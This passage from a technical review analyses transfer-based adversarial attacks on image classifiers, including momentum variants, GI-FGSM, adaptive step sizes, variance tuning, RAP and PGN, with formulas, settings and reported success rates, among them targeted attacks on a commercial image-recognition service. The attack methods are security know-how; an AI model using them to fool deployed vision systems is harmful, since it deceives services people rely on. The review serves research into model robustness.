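| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | At the current image | 10 | 44.5% |
| NI-FGSM | Ahead along the running sum | 10 | 51.9% |
| PI-FGSM | Ahead along the previous gradient | 10 | 60.2% |
| EMI-FGSM | At eleven points along the previous gradient | 110 | 72.7% |

PI-FGSM accounts for more than half of the total gain and requires no extra gradients. The 2026 benchmark found the same order for the other three attacks on VGG-16, with 57.9% for MI-FGSM, 66.5% for NI-FGSM and 84.7% for EMI-FGSM. (The "PI-FGSM" in that benchmark is an unrelated attack.)

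Wang and colleagues found that transfer improved quickly as they increased the number of points on the line to eleven, and only slightly beyond that. Evenly and randomly spaced points worked about equally well, with success rates of 73% to 75% on Inception v4. The direction of the line made a larger difference. Points along the running sum gave considerably lower success rates, which the team attributes to the sum containing too much old information to describe the current neighbourhood.

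Points scattered at random around the image also did considerably worse on ordinary networks, but slightly better on networks trained to resist attack. Distance may explain part of the difference, because the random points lay within one step size of the image, while those on the line could lie farther away. Variance tuning, another extension of MI-FGSM, also samples nearby points at random, but from a larger region.

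EMI-FGSM averages gradients both over the points on the line and over the steps of the attack. Its results are consistent with momentum helping by averaging. The paper says that the sampling steadies the direction and leads to "better local maxima", but like the earlier papers, it reports success rates without measuring the maxima.

### Starting with a full running sum

The running sum is empty when the attack begins, so the first step of MI-FGSM is the same as that of I-FGSM. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, found that before momentum accumulates them, gradients from different steps point in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities close to zero. They consider this randomness a key reason why I-FGSM overfits its surrogate. It also makes a running sum of only one or two gradients unreliable.

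Their remedy, GI-FGSM, runs the attack twice.

1. Run MI-FGSM for P steps with the step size multiplied by S, clipping to the box as usual.
2. Keep the running sum m_P, but throw the altered image away.
3. Run ordinary MI-FGSM for T steps from the original image, starting with m₀ = m_P instead of 0.

The team used P = 5, S = 10 and T = 10, for a total of fifteen gradient computations. With α = ε/T, each step in the first run has length ε, so the gradients come from all over the box. On Inception v4, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate from 44.4% to 54.1%. The average over all twelve pairs of ordinary networks rose from 48% to 60%. The success rate barely rose on networks trained to resist attack until the team also transformed the input images.

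To show that running sums start out unreliable, the team compared sums two steps apart. The cosine between the sums after the first and third steps was almost 0.3 lower than the cosine between those after the eighth and tenth. With the extra run, the gap was less than 0.1. Unrelated gradients would produce almost exactly these gaps, because the cosine between their sums after s and t steps is about √(s/t). This formula gives 0.58 for the first and third steps and 0.89 for the eighth and tenth, a gap of 0.32. Adding five terms to every sum reduces the gap to 0.06. The measurements therefore confirm that the gradients have little in common, but they do not show that the extra run finds a better direction.

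The team also argues, from a first-order approximation, that a step raises the loss more when its direction is consistent with the other gradients. This is correct for the surrogate's loss, but overfitting to the surrogate also raises that loss, so the argument does not explain transfer.

A more informative experiment gave the ordinary attack the same fifteen steps, five long and ten short, without returning to the original image in between. Both attacks used transformed input images. Across the surrogate and six targets, the ordinary attack averaged 68.1% and GI-FGSM 81.3%, so the additional gradients alone do not explain the improvement. If the ordinary attack kept its running sum when it switched to short steps, as momentum attacks normally do, both attacks began the short steps with the same sum. The improvement would then come from GI-FGSM's return to the original image, since that would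 be the only difference between the attacks.

Perturbation size may again play a part. New gradients reverse fewer signs in a sum that already has five terms, so more pixels move steadily towards the edge of the box. In *Looking From the Future*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2024) object that GI-FGSM uses information from the extra run only at the start, and that later gradients dilute it. With the usual settings the dilution is moderate, since the five early gradients still make up a third of the sum at the last step.

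## Why fixed sign steps need not converge

I-FGSM is not guaranteed to converge, though it is often described as converging to a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss. An algorithm converges if, given enough steps, it gets arbitrarily close to some final point. For an attack, that should be a point where no small change to the image raises the loss. But each I-FGSM step moves the pixels by α, no matter how close a maximum is, and with the usual α = ε/T the attack stops only because it has used up its steps.

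Several teams trace the problem to the sign function and have replaced it with other ways of scaling the gradient, some of which provably converge on simple losses. Most of the resulting attacks transfer better than I-FGSM, but convergence does not seem to be the reason.

### What the sign function discards

The sign of the gradient points in a different direction from the gradient itself. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the cosine of the angle between the two:

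cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

Here n is the number of pixel values and ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. For g = (0.5, 0.1), the cosine is 0.6/(1.41 × 0.51) = 0.83, so the angle is 34°. The sign step moves both pixels by the same amount, although the first affects the loss five times as strongly.

If the image has many pixels and the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the cosine between the gradient and its sign is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of 37°. The cosine is lower when a few large entries dominate. This is probably the usual case, because Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues observed in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?* that gradient entries spread over a wide range but mostly lie near zero.

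Whether this angle is a bias, as Cheng and colleagues call it, depends on how one measures a step. Among steps that move no pixel by more than α, the sign step raises a linear loss the most, as the derivation of FGSM showed. A step of the same Euclidean length along the gradient would raise it 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as much, but would move some pixels by more than α. The cosine of the angle is always positive, so a short enough sign step always increases a smooth loss.

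### Circling a peak

For a single pixel x with the loss −x², which peaks at x = 0, I-FGSM with α = 1 moves from 0.4 to −0.6, then back to 0.4, and so on forever. A step proportional to the gradient would shrink as the slope levels off, but a sign step keeps its length. Like v in the two-pixel example, the pixel stays within α of the peak but never settles on it.

For a smooth loss with many pixels, let L be the largest curvature in any direction. Leaving the clip aside, a sign step raises the loss by at least

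α‖g‖₁ − ½Lα²n

The first term is the rise that the linear approximation predicts, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. The loss therefore keeps rising as long as the average absolute gradient entry, ‖g‖₁/n, is above Lα/2. Halving α halves this threshold. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the steps can still cover any distance, and the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero along the way.

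On a smooth loss, shrinking the steps is enough to make sign methods converge. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) also accepts that these methods can converge when the loss is smooth and the gradients contain little noise.

Some evidence suggests that real attacks circle. Ten steps of 1.6 in random directions would change a pixel by 3.9 on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that I-FGSM changed pixels by only 3.2 on average in targeted attacks with these settings. Pixels apparently reversed direction more often than they would by chance, as they would near a peak.

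### A ridge that sign steps cannot climb

Shrinking the steps does not always help. Consider the concave function

J = −(|x₁ − x₂| + c|x₁ + x₂|), with 0 < c < 1

Its graph has a ridge along the line x₁ = x₂, which rises gently to the maximum of 0 at the origin. With c = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ positive, the gradients on the two sides of the ridge are as follows.

| Position | Gradient | Signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
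| x₁ greater than x₂ | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−1, +1) |
| x₁ less than x₂ | (0.5, −1.5) | (+1, −1) |

The gradients on the two sides of the ridge add up to (−1, −1), which points along the ridge towards the origin, but their signs add up to (0, 0). A sign step always lowers one value by as much as it raises the other, so x₁ + x₂ never changes. Whatever its step sizes, an attack that starts at (1.2, 0.8), where J = −1.4, can get no closer to the origin than (1, 1), where J = −1.

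Karimireddy and colleagues published this function with its sign flipped, as a minimisation problem, in a paper about compressing gradients to speed up the training of networks across many machines. They start at (1, 1), which lies exactly on the ridge, where |x₁ − x₂| has no derivative. Their result requires the program to use the derivative from one side of the ridge. If it sets the missing derivative to zero instead, the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) and sign steps head straight for the origin. From a starting point off the ridge, the counterexample holds unless a step lands exactly on the ridge.

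They also note that their counterexamples extend to sign steps with momentum. In this example, momentum with decay factor μ below 0.25 never changes the signs, so the attack stays stuck. With the usual μ = 1, however, five MI-FGSM steps of length 0.3 lead from (1.2, 0.8) to (0, −0.1), where J = −0.15. The attack finds the maximum but does not settle there, because the next step overshoots.

Many networks use activation functions with kinks, and a smooth ridge has the same effect as the sharp kink in this counterexample if it is narrow compared with α. The counterexample doesn't show whether such ridges often stall attacks on real networks.

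### Steps in proportion to the gradient

Cheng and colleagues replace sign(g) with the gradient times a single number ζ, so that pixels with larger derivatives move further:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·ζ·gₜ)

ζ can follow a fixed rule or an adaptive one. The fixed rule sets ζ = √n/‖g‖₂, which gives the step the same Euclidean length as a sign step. The adaptive rule sets ζ to the K-th largest value of 1/|gᵢ|. The pixel whose derivative is K-th smallest in magnitude then moves by exactly α, and pixels with larger derivatives move further.

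The table shows average success rates over 16 pairs of ordinary networks, with ε = 16 and ten steps.

| Attack | With the sign | Fixed rule | Adaptive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| MI-FGSM | 57% | 55% | 60% |

The adaptive rule's figures somewhat overstate its advantage. Cheng and colleagues chose K = 120,000 by trying many values on networks that they also used as targets. These images have 268,203 pixel values, so this K moves more than half of them further than α at each step. If the gradient entries were normally distributed, the step would be about 1.7 times as long as a sign step. The fixed rule is a fairer comparison, and it still improves on I-FGSM by ten points.

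Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule, dividing the gradient by its mean absolute entry. They tested it on targeted attacks with three surrogates and a fourth network as the target. I-FGSM made the target predict the chosen class for 0.8% of the images, MI-FGSM for 3.5% and their attack for 5.0%. Their attack changed pixels by 3.8 on average, compared with 9.8 for MI-FGSM. The average understates the size of their changes, though, because proportional steps concentrate the change on fewer pixels, which gives it a greater Euclidean length than an evenly spread change with the same average.

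These gains cannot come from convergence, because neither the fixed rule nor Zhang and colleagues' rule makes the attack converge. Both rescale every gradient to a standard size, so the steps do not shrink near a peak. With a single pixel, both rules are identical to I-FGSM and oscillate around the peak as it does. They differ from I-FGSM in the direction of the step when there are many pixels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the sign function amplifies gradient entries close to zero, whose signs are unreliable. A pixel with a derivative of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 0.5, although a slight change to the image could flip the sign of the smaller derivative. That derivative is also less likely to have the same sign in another network. Momentum eases this problem by averaging over steps, which would explain why rescaling helps I-FGSM much more than MI-FGSM. Cheng and colleagues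 instead say the fixed rule fails to improve MI-FGSM because the accumulated gradients are so large that the clip cuts off most of the pixels' changes.

### Step sizes that depend on past gradients

If we write sign(gᵢ) as gᵢ/|gᵢ|, I-FGSM looks like ordinary gradient ascent in which each pixel has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so it is largest near a peak, where it should be small.

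*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) instead divides each pixel's gradient by the root mean square of all that pixel's gradients so far, and shrinks α as 1/√t. The resulting attack, AdaI-FGM, applies AdaGrad, a standard training algorithm, to the image. If a pixel's recent gradients are small compared with its earlier ones, its steps are short.

AdaMI, from December 2025, does the same with momentum. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, keep the running sum m of MI-FGSM and add a moving average v of its squares, calculated separately for each pixel:

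vₜ₊₁ = β·vₜ + (1 − β)·mₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ·mₜ₊₁/√vₜ₊₁)

A tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero. With β = 0, √v is |m|, and the step becomes the sign step of MI-FGSM. With a larger β, a pixel whose running sum has recently shrunk moves less. Because v starts at zero, the first step is longer than αₜ by a factor of 1/√(1 − β).

The moving average can also fall, in which case the pixel's step size grows again. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, rule this out with monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, or MDCS. Each pixel has a scale d, which starts at 1 and can never increase:

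dₜ = min(1/|mₜ₊₁|, dₜ₋₁)

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ·dₜ·mₜ₊₁)

Suppose a pixel's entry in the running sum is 2, then 4, then 1. Its scale is 0.5, then 0.25, and it stays at 0.25, so the pixel moves by α, α and α/4. MI-FGSM would move it by α each time. (As with NI-FGSM, the formula only works if the program divides each gradient by its average absolute entry, not by the sum.)

### What the convergence theorems assume

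Both papers prove that their attack converges if the loss is concave over the box and its gradients are bounded, αₜ shrinks as 1/√t, and the momentum factor fades towards zero. Let x* be the best image in the box and x̄ the average of the images along the path. Then

J(x*) − J(x̄) ≤ C/√T

for some constant C, so four times as many steps halve the guaranteed gap. AdaMI's bound can be tighter when most entries of the running sum are small.

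The attacks in the experiments do not quite match the theorems. They return the last image on the path rather than the average. The momentum factor shrinks by only 0.1% per step, or about 1% over ten steps, and MDCS uses a constant αₜ. The constant C in the MDCS proof also grows with the number of pixels, so the bound is very weak for a photograph and ten steps.

The assumption of concavity is a bigger problem. Every local maximum of a concave loss is also a global maximum, so the theorems can't show that an attack avoids or escapes poor local maxima. Both papers justify the assumption by noting that the box is small and that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image. But a loss can rise from one point to another without being concave in between. The theorem about pixel interactions discussed earlier assumes the opposite, a loss that never curves downwards.

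### Whether convergence improves transfer

The table gives average success rates on target models for four of the changes described above, and for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size based on the attack's progress. The rows come from three papers with different networks and budgets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Change | Success rate before | Success rate after |
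| --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM to AdaI-FGM | 24.0% | 47.3% |
| I-FGSM to APGD | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| MI-FGSM to AdaI-FGM with momentum | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| MI-FGSM to AdaMI | 27.0% | 28.9% |
| MI-FGSM to MDCS with momentum | 44.9% | 48.4% |

The large gain in the first row is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because the attacks also differed in step size. I-FGSM used ε/10, while Tao and colleagues chose AdaI-FGM's step size from seven candidates and deliberately did not tie it to ε/T. AdaI-FGM may therefore have made larger changes to the image.

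Step size also complicates the comparison between MDCS and MI-FGSM, because MDCS used an αₜ of two to four times ε/T, while MI-FGSM used ε/T. The success rate of MDCS rose as Tao and colleagues increased this multiple, and levelled off above two. A fairer test would give MI-FGSM the same longer steps. AdaMI gained only two points, and its images were also more distorted than those of MI-FGSM, at 34.6 compared with 30.3 on a standard measure.

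The third row is more informative because the 2023 paper also recorded the surrogate's loss. AdaI-FGM with momentum raised this loss faster than MI-FGSM on every surrogate, but its examples transferred no better to ordinary networks. On networks trained to resist attack, it did worse in all twelve pairs, averaging 10% against MI-FGSM's 15%. Tao and colleagues concluded that solving the optimisation problem more accurately does not by itself improve transfer. The AdaMI paper also concedes that some of its gains are marginal, because transfer depends on more than the optimiser.

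MDCS adds little to attacks that already transfer well. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, adding it to a recent attack that seeks flat maxima left the average success rate at 86%, with gains on four targets and losses on two. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes attacks that vary the step size in other ways, including one that picks it at random. Random step sizes substantially raised PGD's success rate, but they do not make it converge.

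Supporters of the adaptive methods also point to their stability. In the MDCS paper, I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty, while MDCS's held steady. AdaI-FGM was similarly stable in the 2023 tests. Tao and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's decline to steps that do not shrink during the run. But with α = ε/T, the step size is 0.8 in the twenty-step attack and 8 in the two-step attack, so the longer attack should circle a peak ten times more closely. If poor convergence were hurting transfer, twenty steps should have done better than two. I-FGSM's success rate also levelled off in the earlier tests with a fixed step size, so stability is not unique to methods that provably converge.

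The MDCS paper also plots the loss on a ResNet-50 surrogate and on a different target network as the number of steps grows, which Dong and colleagues had not done. Tao and colleagues read the curves as confirming that both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM overfit. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument, because a more exact optimiser could make overfitting worse.

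## Averaging nearby gradients and seeking flat maxima

Maximising the surrogate's loss more exactly does not reliably improve transfer, so several teams have changed the attack's objective. Their attacks maximise some measure of the loss across a neighbourhood of the image instead of the loss at one point. The teams want to find a flat maximum, around which the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. They expect adversarial examples found there to transfer better than those from a narrow peak.

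The idea of seeking flat maxima comes from work on training neural networks. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks do better on new data when small changes to their parameters barely affect the training loss. The attacks below apply the same reasoning to an image's pixels.

### A narrow peak and a broad one

Let x be the change to a single pixel, and let the surrogate's loss J(x) be the largest of these three numbers:

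9 − 4|x − 2|, 7 − |x − 11| and 0

The loss has a narrow peak of height 9 at x = 2 and a broad peak of height 7 at x = 11. I-FGSM starts at x = 0, where the loss is 1, and climbs the narrow peak.

If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted slightly to the left or right, the adversarial image is no longer at the peak.

| Shift of the target's loss | Target's loss at x = 2 | Target's loss at x = 11 |
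| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |

Once the shift exceeds two thirds, the broad peak is the better choice, although it is lower on the surrogate.

The attacker does not know the shift but can compare the peaks on the surrogate. If all shifts of up to 2 in either direction are equally likely, the expected loss on the target equals the surrogate's average loss within a distance of 2 of the peak. Under the worst possible shift, the target loss equals the surrogate's lowest loss within that distance.

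| Measured on the surrogate | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss at the top | 9 | 7 |
| Average loss within 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest loss within 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Steepest slope within 2 | 4 | 1 |

I-FGSM maximizes the loss only at the adversarial example itself. Variance tuning roughly maximizes the average loss over nearby points, reverse adversarial perturbation maximizes the lowest loss among them, and PGN looks for a high loss with small gradients.

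An attack that climbs the average loss within 2 of x can still miss the broad peak. This average also has a local maximum at x = 2, so an attack starting from x = 0 stops there. The example also assumes that the target has the same two peaks as the surrogate. If only the surrogate has the broad peak, its breadth does not help the attack transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) motivates its attack with a similar drawing, but its second curve represents the surrogate with slightly altered parameters. A network with a different architecture may differ from the surrogate in ways that no small shift can describe.

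### Variance tuning

In 2021, Wang and He, in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, introduced VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient of MI-FGSM using gradients from nearby images. At every step the attacker computes the usual gradient gₜ, and also the gradients at 20 random points around the current image. Each of these points differs from the image by up to 1.5ε per pixel. If ḡₜ is the average of the 20 gradients, the correction for the next step is

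vₜ₊₁ = ḡₜ − gₜ

Wang and He call this the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The running sum becomes

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + (gₜ + vₜ)/‖gₜ + vₜ‖₁

and the image moves by α along its sign, as in MI-FGSM. Each step takes 21 gradients.

If μ = 1 and normalisation is ignored, the correction replaces every plain gradient in the running sum except the latest with its neighbourhood average. The first step adds g₀, and the second adds g₁ + ḡ₀ − g₀, so g₀ cancels and the sum is g₁ + ḡ₀. After the third step, the sum is g₂ + ḡ₀ + ḡ₁. Since the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, VMI-FGSM roughly climbs the average loss around the image.

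Wang and He wanted to help the attack escape poor local maxima rather than find flat ones. They hoped a steadier direction would do this, and took the idea from training methods that reduce random variation in the gradient. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps, the correction raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception v4, and from 13.1% to 32.8% on an Inception v3 trained to resist attack. The attack fooled the surrogate on every image with or without the correction.

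### The worst nearby point

Qin and colleagues' attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), maximises the lowest loss in the neighbourhood:

maximise over x′ the minimum over n of J(x′ + n, y), with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

Here x′ is the adversarial image, which must stay in the permitted box, and n is a second perturbation that counteracts the attack. Each step has two parts.

1. Starting from n = 0, take several small sign steps that lower the loss at xₜ + n as far as possible.
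2. Compute the gradient at xₜ + n, and use its sign to move xₜ itself.

With εₙ = 16 and inner steps of size 2, the search for n takes eight gradients, so each step of the attack needs nine. The attack ran for 400 steps. RAP did slightly worse than ordinary attacks early in the run, possibly because the image did not yet fool the surrogate well enough for its surroundings to matter. A late-start version therefore skips the search for n in the first 100 steps, which brings the total to about 2,800 gradients.

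The table shows success rates without the late start. The ordinary attacks also ran for 400 steps of the same size, so RAP's advantage does not come from taking more or larger steps.

| Surrogate and target | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with RAP | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with RAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 34.6% | 57.0% | 50.3% | 75.9% |
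| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 53.0% | 62.5% | 76.2% |

In the last row, RAP does not help I-FGSM but adds almost 14 points to MI-FGSM, so its benefit can evidently depend on the rest of the attack.

Qin and colleagues also tried targeted attacks on Google's commercial image-recognition service, using 500 images. They counted an attack as successful when the chosen class, or one close to it in meaning, appeared among the ten labels the service returned. An attack with momentum and transformed inputs succeeded on 232 images, and adding RAP with the late start raised this to 342.

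### Penalising the gradient norm

A broad peak has gentle slopes, so an attacker can also look for flat maxima by penalising steep gradients. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, start from the objective

J(x′, y) − λ · (the largest ‖∇J‖₂ near x′)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has to cover the neighbourhood because the gradient at the very top of a smooth peak is zero, however narrow the peak is.

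Finding the largest gradient nearby is impractical. The team's attack, PGN (for "penalizing gradient norm"), instead picks a random point near the image and evaluates both the loss and the gradient norm there. If g is the gradient at that point, the attack climbs

L = J − λ‖g‖₂

For this it needs the gradient of L, and so the derivative of ‖g‖₂. That derivative is Hu, where H is the Hessian and u = g/‖g‖₂ is the direction of steepest ascent. Hence

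∇L = g − λHu

For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, H has about 72 billion entries, but the attack needs only the product Hu, the rate at which the gradient changes along u. It can estimate this rate by taking a short step of length r downhill and computing the gradient g* there:

g* ≈ g − r·Hu, so Hu ≈ (g − g*)/r

Substituting this into the formula for ∇L gives

∇L ≈ (1 − δ)·g + δ·g*, with δ = λ/r

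The attack therefore needs two ordinary gradients and no Hessian. Transfer was best at δ = 0.5, where PGN simply averages the two.

For the one-pixel loss J = 8 − x², the exact formula and the average of nearby gradients give the same result at x = −1. The slope there is 2 and the curvature is −2. With λ = 0.25, the exact formula gives 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. A downhill step of 0.5 leads to x = −1.5, where the slope is 3, and the average of 2 and 3 is also 2.5.

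Ge and colleagues added the penalty to I-FGSM and compared the shortcut with exact computation. Processing 1,000 images took 470 seconds with exact computation, 96 with the shortcut and 52 with plain I-FGSM. The shortcut also needed about a fifth as much memory as exact computation. Success rates on Inception v4 were 39.2% with exact computation and 37.9% with the shortcut.

The full attack, PGN, uses 20 random points per step, at distances of up to 3ε per pixel. It computes two gradients at each point, which makes 40 per step and 400 in ten steps. At each step, it averages the gradients and passes the result to the running sum of MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, PGN fooled Inception v4 on 90.6% of the images, compared with 84.5% for RAP, 74.8% for VMI-FGSM and 51.0% for MI-FGSM. On three networks trained to resist attack, PGN's success rate was 45% to 66%, while MI-FGSM's was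 11% to 23%.

Most of this gain appears to come from the random points, not from the penalty. When the team added the penalty to MI-FGSM without sampling any neighbours, the success rate on Inception v4 rose only from 50.8% to 56.4%. For I-FGSM it rose from 28.1% to 33.1%. (The comparison of computing times shows a gain of about ten points for I-FGSM, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

In another test, the team kept the sampling but shortened the downhill step r until g* was almost the same as g. Since λ = δr, this reduced the penalty to almost nothing, yet the attack still fooled Inception v4 on 85.3% of the images, compared with 91.6% at the usual step length. With very short steps, the attack is MI-FGSM with gradients averaged over 20 neighbours. The paper describes it as degrading to MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM without averaging reached only 51%. In these tests, averaging accounts for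 about 34 points of the improvement and the penalty for about six.

### Maximin expected flatness

Maximin expected flatness (MEF) combines averaging with a search for the worst case. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, state its objective in a comparison of attacks. Written as a maximisation, it is

maximise over x′ the minimum over n of [ the average over δ of J(x′ + n + δ, y) ]

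where δ is now random noise. RAP looks for the worst point near the image, whereas MEF looks for the nearby neighbourhood with the lowest average loss. A single unlucky point therefore matters less.

The attack began as neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), which Qiu, Duan and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (2024). At each step, NCS draws 20 random points within 2ε of the image and moves each of them a further 0.15ε per pixel towards a lower value of the objective. Finding the direction of this move would normally take another gradient per point, but NCS reuses gradients from earlier steps, so it needs 20 gradients per step, half as many as PGN. Qiu and colleagues report better transfer than the best earlier attack with half the computation.

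The reused gradients come from other random points around an earlier image. The work on initialising momentum found that gradients from different steps of an attack can have very little in common. If that also holds here, the extra move is little better than a random one.

NCS also subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the loss across the 20 points, to favour neighbourhoods where the loss is even. This weights each point's gradient by 1 − λz, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the point's loss exceeds the average. Qiu and colleagues set λ = α/T, which is about 0.0006 on their pixel scale of 0 to 1. A point two standard deviations above the average therefore loses about 0.1% of its weight, so NCS with these settings differs little from plain averaging over neighbours.

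The paper presents RAP and PGN as special cases of NCS. NCS becomes RAP when it uses one random point and lets that point move through the whole neighbourhood, and it becomes PGN when the points do not move and the neighbourhood is small. In practice, PGN uses a large neighbourhood, as the table shows for ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack | Largest distance per pixel | Gradients per step | Gradients in a full run |
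| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VMI-FGSM | 24 | 21 | 210 |
| RAP with late start | 16 | 1, then 9 | about 2,800 |
| PGN | 48 | 40 | 400 |
| NCS | 32, plus 2.4 | 20 | 200 |

A random point in PGN's neighbourhood differs from the adversarial image by about 28 in a typical pixel, while the attack itself may change a pixel by at most 16. Ge and colleagues found that a neighbourhood of this size gave the best transfer to ordinary networks, and that transfer to networks trained to resist attack kept improving with even larger neighbourhoods. These distances are hard to reconcile with the idea of a flat maximum, where the loss stays high under small changes to the image. Averaging over such a large region favours adversarial examples that still work under heavy noise, which resembles transforming the input more than checking for flatness around a maximum.

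### What the 2025 bound guarantees

Ge and colleagues acknowledge having no theory of why flatness should help transfer. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom developed RAP, write that the RAP paper only assumed the connection, based on an illustration. They set out to prove a bound.

They imagine two populations of networks. The attacker draws K surrogates from one, and the target comes from the other. The risk of an adversarial example is its average failure over a population, so the attacker wants it to be low, and a flat region of low risk corresponds to a flat maximum of the attacker's loss. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

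target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + C

The terms on the right are as follows.

- The surrogate risk is the average failure on the K surrogates.
- The sharpness is how much this average rises at the worst point within a Euclidean distance ρ of the example.
- D measures how differently the two populations can respond to examples whose risk on the surrogate population is at most r. The constants c₁ and c₂ balance it against r.
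- C is a margin for having drawn only K surrogates.

In the simplest version, the loss lies between 0 and 1, there is no c₂r term, and D is the largest difference between the two populations' average losses on any such example.

The proof splits the target risk into two parts, the risk on the surrogate population and the gap between the two populations. In the simplest version, the gap cannot exceed D, which is the largest gap possible. To bound the surrogate risk, Zheng and colleagues adapt a PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard result that limits how far a trained model's test error can exceed its training error. Their version treats the surrogates as the training data and the adversarial example as the trained model.

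Flatness appears only in this second part, which limits the error from testing an example on K surrogates instead of the whole surrogate population. The error from moving from that population to a different kind of network depends on D, which doesn't change when the attacker picks a flatter example from the same set. In the one-pixel example, a broad peak kept the loss high despite the shift between surrogate and target. But the bound accounts for that shift only through D, which the attacker cannot compute without access to the target population.

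The margin C is also very large for images. With d pixel values and a perturbation budget of γ, its main part is about

√( d · log(1 + γ²/ρ²) / (4(K − 1)) )

Zheng and colleagues used K = 200 surrogates and images with d = 268,203. If ρ equals γ, this part of the bound is about 15. The risk can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound doesn't limit it any further. Bringing this part below 1 would take about 46,000 surrogates. A larger ρ also shrinks it, but the sharpness term then covers a wider region. With a single surrogate, K − 1 is zero and there is no bound, yet the success rates given above for VMI-FGSM, RAP and PGN all come from attacks with one surrogate.

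The theorem also assumes that the attacker draws the surrogates independently, but the 200 surrogates in the experiments were successive checkpoints from further training of five networks. Even a tight upper bound would not establish which of two examples transfers better, since the one with the higher bound may still do so.

The same paper tests how much the sharpness term contributes. With ε = 4, the full attack fooled 31 target networks on an average of 46.1% of the images. Without the search for a flat maximum it reached 43.6%, while I-FGSM on the five original networks reached 22.2%. Seeking flatness therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the 23.9-point lead over I-FGSM. It helped more for ordinarily trained transformers and related networks, raising the rate from 36.3% to 42.6%.

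### Cause or by-product

These attacks change several things at once, so their success does not show that flatness causes transfer. Flat maxima could be a by-product of whatever makes the examples transfer.

Qin and colleagues examined the loss around I-FGSM's end points by moving finished examples along a random direction and plotting the loss on the ResNet-50 surrogate. The loss changed more around examples from I-FGSM and MI-FGSM than around those from the same attacks with RAP. Ge and colleagues made similar plots along two random directions for a few images, and PGN's examples lay on larger and smoother peaks than those of rival attacks. These plots are some of the most direct evidence that ordinary iterative attacks end on comparatively narrow peaks. But both teams plotted the surrogate's loss, so the plots do not show whether the target lacks these peaks. Three of the images Ge and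 colleagues plotted were also ones on which only PGN's example had transferred.

Random directions give a limited view of flatness too. The gradient contributes little along them because its terms mostly cancel. If each pixel moves by a random amount of typical size s, the average change in the loss is about

½s² · (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ)

for small s. This depends on the curvature averaged over all directions. A peak can look flat by this measure and still fall away steeply in a few directions, and those may be the ones in which another network differs.

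Averaging may improve transfer because, like momentum, it brings out the part of the gradient that other networks share. The attack would still tend to end in a flat region, since that is usually where the average loss is high, but the better direction would be the reason for the improved transfer. Another possibility is that averaging helps by making the pixel changes depend less on each other. In the experiments on pixel interactions, averaging over noisy copies of the image made them much less dependent.

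PGN's tests come closest to separating the effect of flatness from that of averaging. Adding the penalty to averaging raised transfer success by six percentage points. The extra gradients are unlikely to explain this gain, since sampling more than 12 random points improved transfer to ordinary networks only a little. Flatness may therefore have its own effect, but a much smaller one than the full attack's results suggest.

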